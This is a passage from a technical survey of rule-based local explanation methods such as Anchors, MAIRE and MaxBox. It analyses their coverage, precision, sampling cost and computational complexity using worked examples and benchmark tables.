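| Ten classes, 10% each | 11% |

An average coverage of 10% is about the best any method could achieve on a ten-class dataset, but it would be poor on the first dataset in the table. Comparing raw coverage between datasets is therefore a poor way to judge a method. Even on a single dataset, the average depends on which class the experimenter explains and how often the classifier predicts it. Because Ribeiro and colleagues used balanced data, their coverage for Adult isn't directly comparable with results from a classifier trained on the original data.

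Dividing the joint share by q removes this effect and gives the rule's recall, the share of the class that the rule covers. In the income example, the two rules with 20% coverage have a recall of 79% for high income and 25% for low income. Even when measured by recall, some classes are harder to cover than others. Ribeiro and colleagues note that predictions of very rare classes may need very specific conditions. Coverage for a rare class may therefore fall far below its already low ceiling.

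The inequality only holds if coverage and precision refer to the same D, so it can be used to check what an author has measured. On ModelNet40, a collection of objects in 40 categories, Xing and Lagniez report an average coverage of 36.84% and an average precision of 83.32% for Anchors with one of their classifiers. A rule with those scores would have a joint share of 31%, so its category would have to make up at least 31% of all predictions. At most three of the 40 categories could be that large. These coverages therefore can't plausibly be shares of objects, and the subset formula explains why.

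### How discretisation limits coverage

Anchors can leave a feature free or fix it to its value in x. If the feature is discretised, Anchors fixes it to the interval that contains x, whereas MAIRE, MaxBox and PRIM can move the interval's edges.

An example from Izza and colleagues shows how much this can matter. A classifier predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kg, with the ranges for age and weight given above. The person to explain is 65 and weighs 85 kg. With bins of equal width, and all combinations equally likely, the possible rules are:

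| Intervals available | Narrowest or largest rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bins per feature | age 65 to 80, weight 75 to 100 | 0.80 | 6.25% |
| Ten bins per feature | age 62 to 68, weight 80 to 90 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Movable edges | age 60 to 80, weight 80 to 150 | 1.00 | 23% |

With four bins, no rule reaches a precision threshold of 0.95. Even the narrowest rule, which fixes both features that matter, fails because its weight bin includes people between 75 and 80 kg, whom the classifier labels low-risk. With ten bins, the rule has perfect precision but covers less than a twentieth of the inputs it could. Finer bins make the threshold easier to reach but reduce coverage further.

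Categorical features raise a similar problem, because Anchors and the original version of MAIRE must either fix such a feature to a single value or leave it unrestricted. A box can allow a set of values, such as "little" or "moderate" for the balance in a checking account.

When a rule's intervals have movable edges, widening one interval can mean narrowing another. Dandl and colleagues explain a prediction of moderate credit risk for a 22-year-old who wants to borrow €4,000. If only her age changes, the prediction stays the same from 19 to 75. If only the amount changes, it stays the same from €2,127 to €8,424. But in the box that lets several features vary at once, age runs only from 19 to 22 and the amount from €4,000 to €5,389.

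Sharma and colleagues tested MAIRE against Anchors and LIME on Adult, German credit data and Abalone, a dataset about the age of shellfish. The classifier was a neural network and the precision threshold was 0.95. They measured the coverage of sets of explanations on unseen rows and averaged the results over five trials. MAIRE reached the highest coverage with the fewest explanations on all three datasets.

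All three methods worked on the same discretised data, so this result isn't evidence for movable edges. MAIRE may have gained from being able to join neighbouring bins into one interval. It also picked the explanations in a set differently from the other two, which could account for some of the difference. When Sharma and colleagues ran MAIRE on the original numeric values, coverage on Adult and Abalone was about the same as with bins. On the German data, coverage was clearly better with bins, and they leave the reason for further study. One possible cause is the search, since they acknowledge that gradient steps can end at a box that is the best only among nearby boxes.

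The smooth approximations that make gradient steps possible are much more accurate for coverage than for precision. Over 100 explanations on Adult, the mean squared error was 0.0015 for coverage and 0.3217 for precision. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 4 and 57 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues do not consider the differences significant, but the precision error is more than half the full range. MAIRE limits the effect of this error by comparing the true precision with the threshold to decide when precision needs attention. Rules can still miss the threshold, as do the sample rules for Abalone and the German data, which have coverages of 0.25 and 0.28 and a precision of 0.94.

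### A benchmark of four box methods

Dandl and colleagues compared MaxBox, PRIM, MAIRE and Anchors on six datasets with 315 to 1,473 rows. For each dataset, they trained a box-shaped model, a linear or logistic model, a small neural network and a random forest. They explained each model's predictions for five randomly chosen inputs held out of training, which makes 120 explanations per method and setting. For the two datasets with a numeric target and the two with more than two classes, a prediction counted as unchanged if it stayed within one standard deviation of the original value or class probability.

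Anchors, like the other three methods, had to aim for a precision of 1. Dandl and colleagues divided every numeric feature into 20 bins for its search, with about 5% of the rows in each. A rule with two numeric conditions covers only about 0.25% of the rows if the features are independent. Such narrow bins severely limit coverage, although coarser bins would have made a precision of 1 harder to reach.

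They measured coverage once on the training rows and once on 1,000 new points drawn uniformly from a region around x. To find the region, they changed one feature at a time until the prediction changed. No box with a precision of 1 can extend beyond those limits. Coverage on the new points is a share of this region, so it can be high even for a box that is tiny compared with the whole input space.

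When the methods used the training rows, PRIM had the highest average coverage, but its boxes also included new points with other predictions. MaxBox had the highest precision, followed by MAIRE. Dandl and colleagues conclude that all three outperformed Anchors on both coverage and precision.

Dandl and colleagues' significance tests only partly support this conclusion for coverage. On the training rows, comparing Anchors with the other three methods gives p-values between 0.47 and 0.62, so there is no detectable difference. On the new points, Anchors differs clearly from PRIM and MAIRE. Its difference from MaxBox is not significant, because the p-value of 0.044 is well above the limit of about 0.0014 that they set to account for running 36 tests.

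They show the coverage values only as boxplots, but they give exact figures for a related property. A box is maximal if it can't be extended in any direction without its precision falling below 1. In a maximal, fully precise box, any feature the model doesn't use has its full range, so the reader can see that the feature is irrelevant. The next table shows how often each method's boxes were maximal when it worked from the training rows. Post-processing is an extra step that samples new points in and around a finished box, trims the sides where the prediction differs and extends those where it doesn't.

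| Method | Maximal on training rows | Maximal on new points | Maximal on new points, after post-processing | Model queries, before and after post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxBox | 60% | 6% | 41% | 184 / 55,769 |
| PRIM | 42% | 18% | 39% | 184 / 46,070 |
| MAIRE | 18% | 4% | 41% | 184 / 68,126 |
| Anchors | 27% | 16% | 40% | 26,402 / 94,448 |

MaxBox's fall from 60% to 6% shows that a few hundred rows are a poor guide to the space between them. A box that stops at the outermost suitable row looks complete on the training data, but the classifier may give the same prediction well beyond that row. PRIM's 18% may overstate its performance. The definition counts a box as maximal if it already contains a different prediction, since no extension can bring its precision back to 1, and PRIM's boxes often did.

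Dandl and colleagues also ran the methods on uniformly sampled points, using twice as many points as there were training rows. The share of MaxBox's boxes that were maximal on new points rose from 6% to 24%, while the number of queries rose from 184 to 1,621. Coverage and precision rose slightly on new points but not on the training rows. Post-processing required tens of thousands of extra queries, but it improved coverage and precision for every method. It also made the methods so much more alike that the choice between them mattered less than the extra queries.

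### Searching for the largest box

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the largest box in the whole input space. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, prove that a method that can only query the model cannot feasibly guarantee this. In the worst case, even getting within a fixed factor of the largest volume takes a number of queries that grows like the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30.

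Their own algorithm finds a large box, though not necessarily the largest. It first finds an interval for each feature while holding all other features at their values in x. It then merges groups of features step by step, so that each search covers only a limited space. It accepts a box if several hundred random points inside it all meet the requirement, which gives 99% confidence that at least 99% of the box's volume meets it. In most of the paper, the requirement is that a simple surrogate model, such as LIME's linear one, agrees with the classifier, so the box shows where a reader can rely on the surrogate. Requiring the classifier to make the same prediction as for x instead would turn the box into an ordinary rule.

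Havasi and colleagues compare boxes by volume, without reference to any data. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features and a linear surrogate, their boxes had an average volume of 10^20.9, against 10^6.2 for a simpler method that expands a box one side at a time. The ratio is about 500 trillion, but spread over 30 features it corresponds to intervals that are roughly three times as wide. Because volume in many dimensions magnifies modest differences in width, it is hard to interpret as coverage.

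Results on artificial data are easier to interpret. Havasi and colleagues generated five clusters of 100 points and measured what share of the explained input's cluster fell inside the box. With two features and a linear surrogate, their method captured 82% of the cluster and the simpler method captured 67%. With ten features, the figures were 53% and 14%.

The worst-case result does not apply to a method that can read the model's internals. For tree ensembles, Izza and colleagues find a box with the largest possible coverage among all boxes with a precision of exactly 1. A tree tests each feature only at certain cut points, so between two neighbouring cut points the prediction cannot change. This leaves a finite number of boxes to consider. Two solvers then work in turn:

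1. The first solver proposes the largest box around x that no constraint rules out. At the start there are no constraints, so it proposes the whole input space.
2. The second solver looks for an input in the box with a different prediction.
3. If it finds one, a new constraint rules out every box that contains this counterexample, and the first solver proposes again.
4. If it finds none, the search ends. The box is correct, and every larger one contains a known counterexample.

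The first solver maximises the sum of the logarithms of the interval shares, which is the same as maximising their product but easier for a solver to handle. Izza and colleagues tested the method on 12 numeric datasets, with 25 inputs each, and compared it with explanations whose intervals are correct but not the largest possible. These are some of the results for random forests in which each tree has one vote:

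| Dataset | Features | Coverage of ordinary widened explanations | Coverage of the largest box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 4 | 11.84% | 24.11% |
| Appendicitis | 7 | 5.30% | 18.44% |
| Bupa | 6 | 0.39% | 4.20% |
| Wine | 13 | 1.51% | 3.49% |
| Iris | 4 | 9.65% | 9.85% |

On half of the datasets, the largest box covered at least twice as much on average. For single inputs it covered up to 6,350 times as much, while on Iris there was almost no gain. Requiring a rule to hold without exceptions can keep its coverage low. The largest correct box for Wine covers under 4% of the volume on average, and no search could find a larger one for these forests.

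"Largest" here means largest by volume, assuming all inputs are equally likely. A box can gain volume by covering combinations that nobody has, such as a 20-year-old with 40 years of work experience, so a smaller box elsewhere might apply to more people. Izza and colleagues do not count how many real rows fall inside their boxes, so it is unclear how much of the added volume would cover real people.

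## Run time: what an explanation costs to compute

Anchors spends most of its run time on sampling, because it has to query the model on every altered input it generates. Testing every possible rule this way would take far too long. In the Adult example of Ribeiro and colleagues, a row has 12 features, and a rule can include or leave out each one, so there are 2^12 = 4,096 possible rules. With 30 features there are over a billion. Anchors therefore builds rules up one condition at a time and is designed to query the model only where the result could change the outcome.

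### The search, query by query

The search has five steps:

1. Start with the empty rule, which has no conditions and covers every input.
2. Extend each rule kept so far by one condition, in every possible way. Discard any extension that does not have more coverage than the best valid rule found so far.
3. Sample the remaining candidates until it is clear which B of them have the highest precision, and keep those.
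4. Go on sampling each kept rule until its confidence bounds show whether its precision reaches τ. A rule that passes becomes the best valid rule if it has more coverage than the previous one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no candidates are left.

Step 2 needs no queries because it involves only coverage. Discarding rules in this step is safe because adding a condition never increases coverage. The search continues after finding a valid rule because a longer rule with two broad conditions may cover more inputs than a shorter one with a narrow condition.

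B is called the beam width, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it to 10. With 12 features there are 12 candidates with one condition, and the next round has 11 candidates if B is 1 or 65 if B is 10. A wide beam takes more queries, but it protects the search against an early choice that turns out badly. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a simpler version that keeps one rule at a time and stops at the first valid one.

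Step 3 uses KL-LUCB, which Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013) introduced in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* for multi-armed bandit problems. In these problems, a player faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates and tries to identify the best ones with as few pulls as possible. In Anchors, each candidate rule is a machine, each pull is a query, and the payout rate is the rule's precision. Statisticians have worked on such problems since the 1950s. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) describes a strategy from 1964 that drops machines one after another and samples the rest equally.

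KL-LUCB samples only two candidates at a time, the one with the smallest lower bound among the B current leaders and the challenger with the largest upper bound. Sampling ends when the challenger's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above that leader's lower bound. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so a rule that the search keeps may be up to ten percentage points less precise than one it drops. Without a tolerance, sampling could continue indefinitely when two candidates are equally good.

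The source code that the software company Seldon publishes for its explanation library Alibi makes it possible to count the queries. It draws samples in batches of 100 and reuses old samples that happen to satisfy a new rule. Take the three-feature classifier from the worked example again, with (1,1,1) as the input to explain, all eight inputs equally likely and τ at 0.95. With a beam width of 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, and with estimates that happen to match the true precisions, the search runs like this:

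| Stage | Candidates and their precision | New queries |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | empty rule 0.375 | 100 |
| One condition | "A" 0.75, "B" 0.50, "C" 0.50 | 600 |
| Two conditions | "A and B" 1.00, "A and C" 1.00 | 0 |
| Three conditions | discarded, because coverage is too low | 0 |

The candidates with two conditions need no new queries, because about half of the 350 samples for "A" also satisfy B and about half satisfy C. The search returns one of these two rules after 700 queries. Sampling is worthwhile only when there are too many inputs to list. This classifier has only eight possible inputs, so eight queries would have given the exact answer.

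Ranking the candidates took the 600 queries in the second row, and it takes many more when the leading candidates have similar precision. Suppose two of 12 candidates lead with a precision of 0.8 each. With the same settings, Seldon's code needs over 2,000 queries for each of the two before it can choose. Raising ε to 0.15 reduces this to below 1,000.

Alibi uses 0.15 by default for tabular data, with a δ of 0.1 and a beam width of 1. All three settings make the search faster and less thorough than in the 2018 paper, so two experimenters who both report standard Anchors settings may have run quite different searches.

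### Why certainty takes samples

Once a rule has survived the ranking, the search still has to establish that its precision is at least τ. The number of samples this takes is roughly

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / KL(p, τ)

where p is the rule's true precision and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily samples can tell p and τ apart:

KL(p, τ) = p ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))

A perfect rule is the easiest case to check. A rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 gives n matching predictions in a row with probability 0.95^n, which falls below 0.05 at n = 59. After 59 matches in a row, one can therefore rule out a precision of 0.95 or less at δ = 0.05. The formula gives 58. For other rules, with τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, it gives:

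| True precision | KL(p, τ) | Samples needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0247 | about 120 | accept |
| 0.97 | 0.0049 | about 610 | accept |
| 0.96 | 0.0011 | about 2,700 | accept |
| 0.94 | 0.0010 | about 3,000 | reject |
| 0.75 | 0.2251 | about 13 | reject |

Run time depends mainly on how far a rule's precision is from the threshold τ. Close to τ, halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of samples, and a rule with a precision of 0.955 would need about 11,000. Requiring more certainty has a smaller effect, as lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 adds only about 50% more samples. Clearly good and clearly bad rules are therefore quick to accept or reject, and a single borderline rule can account for most of the run time.

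This simplified lower-order estimate assumes that the observed share of matching predictions equals p, that the search checks the bounds only once, and that it tests only one rule. To keep its guarantee, a real search has to allow for all the rules it tests. With a beam width of 10 and 12 features, Seldon's code replaces ln(1/δ) = 3.0 with 7.7, which multiplies the number of samples by about 2.6. Ranking requires additional queries.

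Seldon's code also needs fewer samples because it accepts a rule if the estimated precision is at least τ and the lower bound is above τ − 0.05, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues require the lower bound to pass τ itself. With τ = 0.95, the simple formula gives about 120 samples instead of 2,700 for a rule with a precision of 0.96. However, the code only establishes that the precision is above 0.90, so a rule with a true precision of 0.93 can pass by chance.

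At τ = 1, sampling cannot guarantee that a rule meets the threshold, because exceptions remain possible after any finite number of matching predictions. An implementation therefore has to stop at some bound below 1. Dandl and colleagues counted 26,402 queries per explanation for Anchors in this setting, so their figure is a poor guide to how many queries it needs at the usual threshold.

### Saving queries by reusing old rules

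*MAnchors* reduces the number of queries by starting some searches from a stored rule instead of the empty rule. When it explains an input from scratch, it stores an intermediate rule that has reached a precision of 0.8. For a new input, it looks for a similar one in memory. If it finds one, it adapts the stored rule to the new input and adds conditions until the precision reaches τ. Otherwise, it runs the ordinary search, and the lookup adds negligible time.

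To adapt a rule to a new input, the method replaces each condition with one on the input's most similar feature value. For tabular data, the paper defines similarity as the difference between two numbers. Taken literally, this could turn a condition about an age of 40 into one about 40 working hours. This mistake would not make the final rule unreliable, because the method tests the rule's precision again, but it could leave in a useless condition. The method tries to remove such conditions with a small number of extra samples.

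The 2026 conference version of the paper reports these average times per explanation for 1,600 people from the Adult dataset:

| Classifier | Anchors | MAnchors | Speed-up | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 2.11 | 54% |
| Neural network | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87 | 51% |
| Boosted trees | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76 | 46% |

The time saved closely follows the number of samples saved, which supports the view that sampling takes up most of the run time. The saving in time is larger when queries are slow. For a language model that classified film reviews, the average time fell from 513 to 59 seconds.

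The speed-up makes the rules slightly worse. The settings came from a search for the greatest speed-up that changed average coverage by less than 10% and average rule length by less than 25%. For the language model, average rule length grew from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions (24%), and average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. The limits apply to averages, so an individual explanation may worsen by much more.

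The experiments use δ = 0.6, which the paper describes as the default for Anchors, but Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.05, and Alibi's default is 0.1. Under the paper's definition of δ, a rule then has to reach the precision threshold with a probability of only 40%. In one place the paper treats δ as the confidence, in which case the probability would be 60%, still far below the usual 95%. The guarantee for each rule is therefore very weak, even if the average precision is high.

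A δ of 0.6 also makes the search faster than a δ of 0.05 would. In the simple formula, ln(1/δ) falls from 3.0 to 0.5, so a rule with a precision of 0.96 needs about 450 samples instead of 2,700. Ranking speeds up much less, because for 12 candidates the corresponding term in Seldon's code falls by only about a fifth. Both methods in the table ran with the same δ, so the comparison is fair, but at 0.05 the times in seconds would probably be higher and the speed-up might be different.

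### How run time grows with the number of features

More features mean more candidates in every round. In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) measured this effect while testing a method that combines feature weights for many inputs into one set of rules for the whole classifier. They trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets and used Anchors, with a precision threshold of 0.9, as a baseline. The time for Anchors is the total for explaining every input in a set, excluding the later step of selecting which rules to keep.

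| Dataset | Features | Inputs | Anchors, total | Anchors, per input | CFIRE, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breastw (tumours) | 9 | 1,000 | 397 s | 0.4 s | 102 s |
| spambase (e-mails) | 57 | 921 | 7,504 s | 8.1 s | 192 s |

With 6.3 times as many features, Anchors took about 20 times as long per input. The run time grew faster than the number of features, but much more slowly than if it had doubled with every added feature, which would have multiplied it by 2^48. *MAnchors* estimates that, for rules of equal length and equally fast queries, the average run time grows like n log(n) log(n/τ), where n is the number of features. This predicts a factor of 21. The close agreement may be a coincidence, because the datasets also differ in how long the rules need to be and in how many candidates are nearly tied.

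CFIRE's own time barely doubled, and it was between 3 and 113 times faster than Anchors on every dataset except a small one about blood donors. Its times include computing three kinds of feature weights. But Anchors can explain a single e-mail in about 8 seconds, whereas CFIRE has to process the whole set before it returns anything. CFIRE therefore saves time only for a user who wants at least 24 explanations on spambase, or at least 257 on breastw. Its rules also describe classes, so it may have no rule that covers a particular input.

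### What a reported time includes

The published figures measure different things:

| Source | Unit | What the figure covers | Special circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MAnchors* | seconds, samples | one explanation, averaged over 1,600 inputs | includes filling the memory |
| Müller and colleagues | seconds | a whole set of inputs | leaves out rule selection |
| Dandl and colleagues | model queries | one explanation | requires a precision of 1 |
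| *ReasonX* | seconds | one explanation, averaged over 100 inputs | some inputs get no rule |

Run time in seconds depends on the computer, the code and the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues reported "a few seconds to few minutes" per explanation in 2018. In the *MAnchors* experiments, the same method took 0.18 seconds for boosted trees and 47 times as long for a random forest on the same data. The number of queries to the classifier is easier to compare between computers, but it leaves out the method's own calculations. A solver may need no queries and still run for hours. An experimenter should therefore report both measures, and time all methods on the same machine with the same classifier.

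Many methods do some of their work in advance. Alibi first cuts the numeric features into intervals, and *ReasonX* needs a decision tree that imitates the classifier. If the set-up takes S seconds and each explanation then takes t seconds, the average time for N explanations is S/N + t, so which method looks faster can depend on N. *MAnchors* has a similar start-up phase because its memory is empty at first. This phase lasts for up to 100 inputs per category, so a user who wants only a few explanations will get little of the reported speed-up.

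Query counts can also leave out set-up. Dandl and colleagues report 184 queries for MaxBox, PRIM and MAIRE, one for each row in the region these methods search. This figure apparently doesn't include the queries needed to find that region.

A method can look faster than it is if it returns no rule for some inputs. *ReasonX* is roughly 10 to 100 times faster than Anchors, but it returns no rule when its tree is not confident enough about an input. If those inputs are also the difficult ones, an average over the rest understates its run time. Time limits create the same problem. On the event log where Anchors finished only 4.26% of its searches within Bassan and colleagues' limit of 600 seconds, an average over the finished searches could not exceed 600 seconds. Each unfinished search would have taken at least 600 seconds, so the average over all searches would have been at least 574 seconds.

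If no rule reaches the precision threshold, Seldon's code instead returns the most precise rule it found and logs a warning. These searches tend to be long because, without a valid rule to compare against, the code can't discard candidates for low coverage and continues until it has used every feature. An experimenter who doesn't read the warnings will record a slow search and a rule with too little precision, but won't record that the search failed to find a valid rule.

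A search can also end almost at once. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) compares Anchors with solver-based explanations for linear classifiers that can decline to classify an input. The rules from Anchors had an average length of 0.19 conditions on a credit-card dataset and 0.16 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, so at least 81% and 84% of them must have been empty. An empty rule is valid whenever the classifier gives the same prediction for nearly all inputs, and Seldon's code stops there if the first 100 samples all agree. The average time on such a dataset mostly measures how quickly Anchors returns an empty rule. Reporting the share of empty rules next to the time would show this.

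A fair comparison of run times also requires every method to use the same precision threshold and the same δ. A threshold of 0.9 or a δ of 0.6 is easier to satisfy than a threshold of 0.95 and a δ of 0.05, and for borderline rules this can change the run time by more than the speed-ups under discussion.

### How hard it is to find the best rule

Anchors is not guaranteed to find the rule with the largest coverage, because no known method can always find it quickly. Complexity theory gives stronger evidence of this difficulty than the large number of possible rules does, since a clever algorithm might not have to check every rule. It studies whether any algorithm can always solve a problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. A problem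 is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, which would mean that P = NP.

Finding the largest box that contains no row of the wrong class is NP-hard if the search can choose which features define the box. Dandl and colleagues cite the 2002 paper that introduced MaxBox for this result, and note that it still applies when the box must contain a particular input.

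Rules that allow some exceptions are even harder to compute. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) consider classifiers with yes/no features and treat all inputs as equally likely. They ask whether holding some set of at most k features at their values in x keeps the prediction the same with probability at least δ, which is the precision threshold τ. For 0.5 ≤ τ < 1, this problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which they describe as "beyond the scope of conventional computing".

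It is difficult both to choose among the possible sets of features and to check whether a given set reaches the threshold. The check can require an exact count of the inputs for which the prediction stays the same. Sampling avoids this count if a margin of error is acceptable. A method then only has to distinguish sets at or above the threshold from sets clearly below it, much as Seldon's code does with its tolerance of 0.05.

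Choosing the set remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest possible size, where d is the number of features and α is any fixed number above 0. Returning all the features is always within a factor of d. For 100 features and α = 0.1, the two factors are about 63 and 100. These numbers only illustrate the theorem, which is about growth as d increases, but they suggest that a fast algorithm can guarantee little more in the worst case than returning every feature does.

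This result is about the shortest rule, whereas Anchors looks for the rule with the largest coverage. Under the assumptions of Wäldchen and colleagues, the shortest rule also has the largest coverage, because a rule with k conditions always covers a fraction 2^(−k) of the inputs. A method that could always find the rule with the largest coverage quickly would therefore also solve their problem.

NP-hardness concerns the worst-case classifier, and it does not mean that the search must take exponential time. Solvers find exact answers for many real models, including the largest boxes that Izza and colleagues computed for random forests. Restricting the type of classifier also helps. For a decision tree, adding up the probabilities of the leaves gives the exact precision of a rule. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that restricting the classifier to decision trees lowers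 the complexity of deciding whether a small enough set exists from NP^PP to NP.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) uses a weaker requirement. A set of features qualifies if removing any single one would push the precision below the threshold, even if a much smaller set exists. An algorithm can find such a set in polynomial time for decision trees and several other kinds of model.

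Explaining many inputs together can also be easier than explaining one. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) looks for a single set of features that makes predictions consistent across all inputs. It reports that a greedy algorithm gets within a constant factor of the best solution when the features vary independently and the distribution comes from a fixed number of samples. No comparable guarantee is possible for a single input, even under these conditions.

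## Why precision and coverage conflict, and when they do not

Adding a condition to a rule leaves fewer inputs that satisfy it, so coverage falls, but precision does not always rise. The usual explanation for the conflict between precision and coverage relies on precision rising, on the grounds that the remaining inputs are more like x. It therefore fails to show that a rule can gain on one score only by losing on the other. A different argument does establish a conflict, but only between the best rules available for an input.

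### Adding a condition never increases coverage

Every input that satisfies "A and B" also satisfies "A", so adding a condition to a rule cannot increase its coverage. This holds for any classifier and any distribution D. Coverage can stay the same, however. Every husband in a real dataset should also be married, so adding "married" to the rule "husband" barely reduces coverage.

### Adding a condition can lower precision

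The three-feature classifier from the worked example predicts 1 when A and at least one of B and C are present. The input to explain is now (1,0,0), which has only A and gets the prediction 0. All eight inputs are again equally likely.

| Rule | Inputs that satisfy it | Of these, predicted 0 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |
| A present | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B absent | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
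| A present, B absent | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B absent, C absent | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

Adding "A present" to the empty rule reduces precision from 0.625 to 0.25, and adding it to "B absent" reduces precision from 0.75 to 0.50. The condition is true of the input, but most inputs with A get the opposite prediction. Similarly, a bank might refuse a loan to someone with a high salary and large debts. Adding the high salary to the rule narrows it to people who mostly get loans.

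This classifier is monotone, which means that adding a feature to an input never changes the prediction from 1 to 0. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, show that monotone classifiers are comparatively easy to explain. If all inputs are equally likely, then for a prediction of 0, adding an "absent" condition never lowers precision and adding a "present" condition never raises it. The reverse holds for a prediction of 1. A search can therefore leave out the conditions that never raise precision.

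Other classifiers are less predictable. One of Arenas and colleagues' examples amounts to a classifier with three yes/no features that predicts 1 unless exactly two of them are present. For the input (1,1,1), precision depends only on the number of conditions:

| Conditions in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.125 |

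Suppose the precision threshold τ is 0.6, and a method starts with all three conditions and tries to drop them one at a time. Every rule with two conditions falls below the threshold, so the method drops none. It returns the full rule, which covers an eighth of the inputs, although the empty rule also meets the threshold and covers all of them.

Adding conditions to a rule with a precision of 1 cannot reduce its precision, so if dropping one condition breaks the guarantee, dropping more cannot restore it. A method that computes sufficient reasons can therefore test conditions one at a time to find a rule from which none can be dropped. This shortcut fails when the required precision is below 1. Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a rule from which no group of conditions can be dropped without falling below the required precision, even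 when the classifier is a single decision tree.

### Why precision still rises on average

If longer rules can be less precise, it may seem odd that people so often observe the opposite. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove a result that helps to explain this. Choose a set of features, give every input a rule that fixes those features at its own values, and average the precision of these rules over all inputs. Adding a feature to the set never lowers this average. For the three-feature classifier:

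| Features fixed | Precision for (1,0,0) | Average precision over all eight inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| A | 0.25 | 0.813 |
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| A, B and C | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Fixing A divides the eight inputs into two groups of four. When A is 0, all four inputs get the prediction 0. When A is 1, three inputs get the prediction 1 and only (1,0,0) gets 0. Fixing A therefore raises precision for seven inputs and lowers it for (1,0,0).

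In general, splitting a group never lowers its average precision. If a class makes up a share p of a group, then a fraction p of the group's members each have a precision of p, so the group's average precision is the sum of p² over its classes. Splitting the group leaves the average share of each class unchanged when the subgroups are weighted by size, and the average of the squared shares is never less than the square of the average share.

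This result concerns using the same features for every input, whereas Anchors chooses conditions for each input separately. Anchors favors the most precise candidates, so precision is even more likely to rise as its rules grow.

The result also requires samples drawn from the population of inputs that satisfy the rule, which the Anchors sampler does not always provide. Suppose two yes/no features always agree, each value is equally common, and the classifier predicts 1 only when the features differ. Every real row gets the prediction 0, so the empty rule has a precision of 1. To evaluate a rule that fixes one of the features, the sampler pastes that feature's value into random rows. In half of them the features no longer agree, so the estimated precision falls to 0.5 for every input.

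### The highest coverage at each threshold

Raising the precision threshold τ can disqualify some rules but cannot make new ones qualify, so the best coverage among the qualifying rules cannot rise. This explains the conflict regardless of how a rule's length affects its precision.

These are all eight rules for the input (1,1,1), which gets the prediction 1. A rule dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one.

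| Rule | Precision | Coverage | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.375 | 1.00 | none |
| A | 0.75 | 0.50 | none |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | "A" |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | "A" |
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.25 | none |
| A and C | 1.00 | 0.25 | none |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0.25 | "A", "B", "C", "A and B", "A and C" |
| A, B and C | 1.00 | 0.125 | "A and B", "A and C" |

At τ = 0.75, four rules qualify, and "A" has the highest coverage, 0.5. At τ = 0.95, "A" no longer qualifies, and the highest coverage is 0.25. Any rule more precise than "A" has at most half the coverage of "A".

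The best achievable coverage falls in steps as the precision threshold τ rises. It stays at 0.25 between τ = 0.76 and τ = 1, so a user can require a precision of 1 instead of 0.76 without losing coverage. However, coverage must fall below 1 once τ exceeds the share of inputs that get the same prediction as x, because the empty rule, which covers every input, then fails the threshold and the class-frequency ceiling applies.

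*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) shows that lowering the required precision from 1 to 0.999999 can make the shortest rule arbitrarily shorter. In its example, every rule with a precision of 1 needs 251 features.

Accepting a tiny loss of precision can greatly increase a rule's coverage. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 yes/no features, giving 1,000 points for the first and 1 point for each of the others, and predicts 1 when the total is at least 1,250. Take an input that has every feature, and let all inputs be equally likely. A rule that fixes only the first feature covers half of all inputs. It is correct when at least 250 of the other 999 features are present. On average about 500 are, and the probability of fewer than 250 is less than one in 10^50. A rule that guarantees the prediction must also fix at least 250 of the other features, so it covers at most 2^(−251)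 of inputs, or less than one in 10^75.

A rule with precision just below 1 and a longer rule with precision 1 both meet a threshold of 0.95, but a method that requires precision 1 has to return the longer rule. Sufficient reasons can therefore have very low coverage even when a much broader rule would almost never fail.

### When both scores can improve

The threshold argument applies to the best rule for each τ. A method that returns a worse rule can increase both precision and coverage by choosing a better one. In the table of eight rules, replacing "B and C" with "A" raises precision from 0.50 to 0.75 and doubles coverage. For the input (1,0,0), the rule "A present, B absent" has lower precision and lower coverage than a rule with no conditions.

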